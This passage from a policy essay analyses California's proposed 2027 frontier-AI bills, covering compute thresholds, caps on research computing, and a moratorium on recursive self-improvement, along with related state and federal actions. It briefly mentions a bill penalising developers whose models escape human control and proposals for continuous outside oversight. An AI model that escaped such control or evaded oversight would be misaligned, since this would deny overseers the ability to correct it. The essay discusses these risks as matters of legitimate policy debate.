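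On the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. Epoch AI's mid-2025 count suggests the lower limit would cover many more models. The startup with the $8 million model would still be exempt because it used about 6 × 10^24 operations. But if a dollar buys 1.8 times as much training each year, the same budget would pass 10^25 in about eleven months. The startup would then have to meet the lighter duties, unless the final bill sets a minimum in dollars.

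The company planning a $150 million model for 2027 would go from SB 53's lighter duties to AB 1's strictest ones. Critics predicted this widening, but it also corrects the main weakness of a revenue threshold, which is that it exempts a rich laboratory with no sales. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI, had asked for this change in a statement included in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Even the lower limit might miss capable models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations fall just below it.

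### SB 27: limits on research and speed

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a different kind of law. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that its author, Senator Josh Becker, thinks AI is "just moving too fast". Under the bill, large developers would have to publish monthly accounts of how they divide their computing between safety work, research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the accounts.

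The Office of Emergency Services could then cap the share of computing that goes to research, require a minimum share for safety, and make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next. Mowshowitz adds that the bill allows limits on how fast capability increases, as well as absolute ceilings on it. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the office would review the limits every quarter, and Becker expects them to apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name.

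The bill contains some restraints. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing a limit.

A cap on the share of computing delays research without changing how fast it grows afterwards. If a laboratory's total computing keeps growing at the same rate, the delay is

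delay in years = ln(old share ÷ new share) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Suppose the state halves the share of its computing that a laboratory may use for research. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year. If the laboratory's total computing grew at that rate, it would regain its old level of research computing in about five and a half months. If its computing only doubled each year, this would take a year. The state would have to keep tightening the cap to slow growth for good, which may be why the bill provides for quarterly reviews. A share-based cap also favours companies with many customers, because the computing used to serve them raises the total from which the state calculates the research allowance. Mowshowitz notes that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon liked other parts of SB 27 but worried about this kind of cap.

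A waiting period works differently because its effect grows for as long as the rule lasts. If a laboratory takes four months to produce each model with the help of the previous one, a one-month wait makes every cycle five months long. After five years the laboratory would have finished 12 cycles instead of 15, a point it could have reached a year earlier without the wait.

Limits on capability itself would be the most direct, but they would share the measurement problems of a capability threshold.

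### SB 11 and the other proposals

Mowshowitz describes SB 11 as an outright moratorium. It appears to be the bill from Senator Jerry McNerney that The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes as a temporary pause on recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also calls the moratorium temporary. The effect of such a bill, like that of the self-improvement caps the state recommended in November, depends on how it defines self-improvement. AI already helps with much ordinary programming in laboratories, so a broad definition would halt most of their work, while a narrow one might stop very little.

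A second McNerney bill would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators, whose use was voluntary under his earlier law, SB 813. Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills that day, including one with criminal penalties for developers whose models escape human control, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Y Combinator's warning about jail was wrong about SB 1047, but founders would have better grounds for a similar worry about the 2027 bills.

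### Slower frontier AI and slower technology

The three main bills would slow different things.

| Bill | Companies it would bind | Effect on frontier AI | Effect on other technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1 | Developers of models above 10^25 operations; strictest duties above $100 million a year in research spending | Some delay for assessments; a forced stop only in an emergency | Little, though cheaper computing would bring in smaller developers |
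| SB 27 | The five fastest-moving laboratories, by Becker's account | A deliberate slowdown, whose size the state would set | None directly; new AI tools would arrive later |
| SB 11 | Developers working on self-improving AI | A halt to that research while the moratorium lasts | None directly; depends on what counts as self-improvement |

Mowshowitz, who also supports SB 27, acknowledges that it could "seriously slow down capabilities progress" and says that this is its purpose. If SB 27 passed and the state used its powers fully, frontier AI would slow down, as the critics predict, but technology in general would not necessarily do so. A drug company, a battery maker or the startup that processes insurance claims would have no new duties under the bill and could keep using every model already on sale.

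A dynamist would answer that many other fields now use frontier models for research, so delaying these models also delays discoveries elsewhere. That harm is real but limited. A one-off six-month delay to the best models would delay work that depends on them by six months at most, and work that can use a cheaper model by less. Open-weight models were already close behind the leaders, and smaller developers would be free to catch up. Slowing AI development for many years would be much worse, because the losses would accumulate and spread to everything built on AI.

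California regulates many ordinary uses of technology through other laws. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists bills from the 2026 session that would bind employers, advertisers, healthcare providers, chatbot companies and lawyers. SB 947, for example, would forbid employers to discipline or fire someone solely on the output of an automated system. These bills come from concerns about work, privacy and consumer protection that predate SB 53. Newsom also signed 17 AI bills in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. The broad laws went ahead without the narrow one, which counts against the idea that a narrow law leads to broad ones.

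### Earlier law or recent incidents

Bauer-Kahan's office gives both explanations for AB 1, presenting the bill as a way to strengthen SB 53 and citing the attack on Hugging Face. Politicians' stated reasons are weak evidence anyway. When Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, Senator Jerry McNerney pointed to something the public had learned about AI agents "just this week", according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But McNerney had been promoting outside certification of AI for about eighteen months by then.

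The idea of outside oversight came before the incidents. SB 1047 included yearly audits in 2024, as did SB 53 for a few weeks in 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes an early version of SB 813 that offered companies immunity from civil suits over an AI system if a private body had certified it. The version that became law made outside review voluntary and dropped the immunity, and three months later legislators proposed making the review compulsory. The incidents helped an existing proposal regain support, much as the critics' argument about precedent would suggest.

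Unlike SB 27, neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 limited how much computing a company could use for research. Mowshowitz thinks a bill like SB 27 would have been far outside acceptable opinion even a year earlier. He would not have endorsed it then, but does now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Becker gives similar reasons. The week before, the National Security Agency had warned that AI might make some forms of encryption vulnerable. Faster progress and fear of self-improvement explain SB 27 better than SB 53 does, although SB 27 would use the same state office.

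Congress offers a rough comparison because it had never passed a frontier AI law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and others presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill goes further than SB 27, although Congress had no narrow law to expand. This shows that drastic proposals can appear without a narrow rule before them. It does not show what Congress as a whole would do, because Sanders has long favoured strict rules for large companies.

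The evidence on agencies and constituencies is mixed. After the Hugging Face attack, the Office of Emergency Services defended a narrow reading of SB 53 rather than trying to enlarge its role. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, did ask for more and is a formal sponsor of AB 1 and SB 27.

Encode sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 before sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, so the same advocates have asked for more each time. But Encode existed before any of these laws and did not depend on them for its purpose. Evaluators fit the critics' concern better, because a legal duty to hire them would create their market. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits. Several OpenAI employees have also praised the new bills, which fits poorly with the theory that regulators and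 their clients push rules onto an unwilling industry.

Critics can also fairly say that supporters of SB 53 expected stricter rules to follow it, as the Carnegie guide did. Supporters would call that learning, while Thierer would call it a slippery slope. It is learning only if the state would also loosen its rules in response to good news, and California has not yet had occasion to do so.

Future evidence could separate the two explanations. All 50 states saw the same incidents in 2026, but only a few had frontier laws. If those states now tighten their rules much faster than similar states without such laws, the earlier laws probably matter. States that regulate first tend to be keener on regulation, so the comparison would have to allow for that. SB 27 would provide a second test, since the state would review the bill's limits every quarter. If the limits only ever tightened, whatever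 the laboratories reported, that would strongly support the critics.

The investment step in the argument has the least support so far, because funding for Californian AI companies grew after SB 53 took effect. That growth is weak evidence about SB 27, since a limit on research might reduce what a company can sell, while disclosure rules do not, and investors have had hardly any time to react.

### New York and Illinois

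SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues, so the critics were right that a Californian rule would spread. But the rule did not become broader everywhere it spread. The New York legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, months before Newsom signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, that version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have imposed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations.

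Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to weaken it and bring it close to California's milder law. They dropped the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added an office to oversee developers.

SB 53 had already been weakened in the same way, which *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes to lobbying by the technology industry. The critics' argument covers the pressure on legislators from officials and campaigners but not the pressure from companies, which won most of the contests of 2025.

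By September 2026 the pressure had changed direction again. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* that AI policy leaders from California, Illinois and New York called for a framework in which developers would negotiate shared timelines with policymakers and outsiders would verify them. All three states already had, or were developing, rules like SB 53. This is consistent with narrow laws leading to wider ones, but also with the simpler explanation that the states most worried about AI acted first both times.

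### Attempts to override state laws

Thierer proposed in 2024 that Congress give AI a "learning period" in which states could not regulate it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Axios' *California AI bills advance as Congress considers state-level regulation ban* (2025) quotes California state senator Steve Padilla as saying he could not think of a "more irresponsible or stupid thing to do". The US Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. By September the idea was back in Congress, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025).

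President Trump tried another route in December 2025, by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on the list. He also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress an outline for a law that would stop states from regulating AI development.

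An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress or a court can, and SB 53 was still in force a year later. Moses expects the task force, whose targets include California's laws, to resist any binding safety standard the state adopts. The threat has not discouraged California so far. Bonta supports the new bills partly because he is "not holding [his] breath" for Congress, and other states have the same reason to act if promised federal rules never arrive.

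Overriding state laws would stop the expansion the critics fear, at least at the state level. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what replaced those laws. A federal law with its own safety duties would resolve the complaint about differing rules. A ban on state laws alone would leave the laboratories bound only by general law and their own promises. Such a ban might also lead to a harsher reaction, and the Sanders bill shows what some members of Congress would then propose.

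### The cost of many different rules

Companies complain that they will have to follow 50 different sets of AI rules. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, counted 1,093 state AI bills in 2025, but few of them concerned frontier models, and most bills fail. SB 53 was one of 11 AI bills that California's legislature sent to Newsom that year.

Existing laws for frontier developers are so similar that most of the compliance work overlaps. A company that can report an incident within New York's 72 hours can also meet California's 15-day deadline. If AB 1 passed, a process built for its 24-hour deadline would satisfy both. The company would still pay lawyers to compare definitions and send reports to several offices, but this is a modest expense for a firm with $500 million in revenue. Two laws conflict only when one forbids what the other requires, which is rare for disclosure rules. The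 complaint is stronger for a small company that sells hiring software in 30 states, each with its own rule about automated decisions. That company's difficulties come from laws on the use of AI, so repealing SB 53 would not help it.

A better objection is that one large state may decide for all the others. No laboratory will run a slower research programme in California than in Texas, so SB 27's limits would in practice apply across the country, and people elsewhere could not vote out the officials who set them. The Constitution does not clearly forbid this. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. But that law applied to meat sold in California. A limit on research computing could apply to work done in another state's data centre that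 never reaches a customer, and a court might well treat it differently.

If AB 1 or SB 27 passes in 2027 through the ordinary process, it will take effect in January 2028. Moses explains that an earlier start would need a two-thirds vote, inclusion in the budget or emergency powers. A January 2028 start may be too late for people who expect self-improving AI within a year, so they have a reason to ask for emergency measures that would bypass much of the usual debate.
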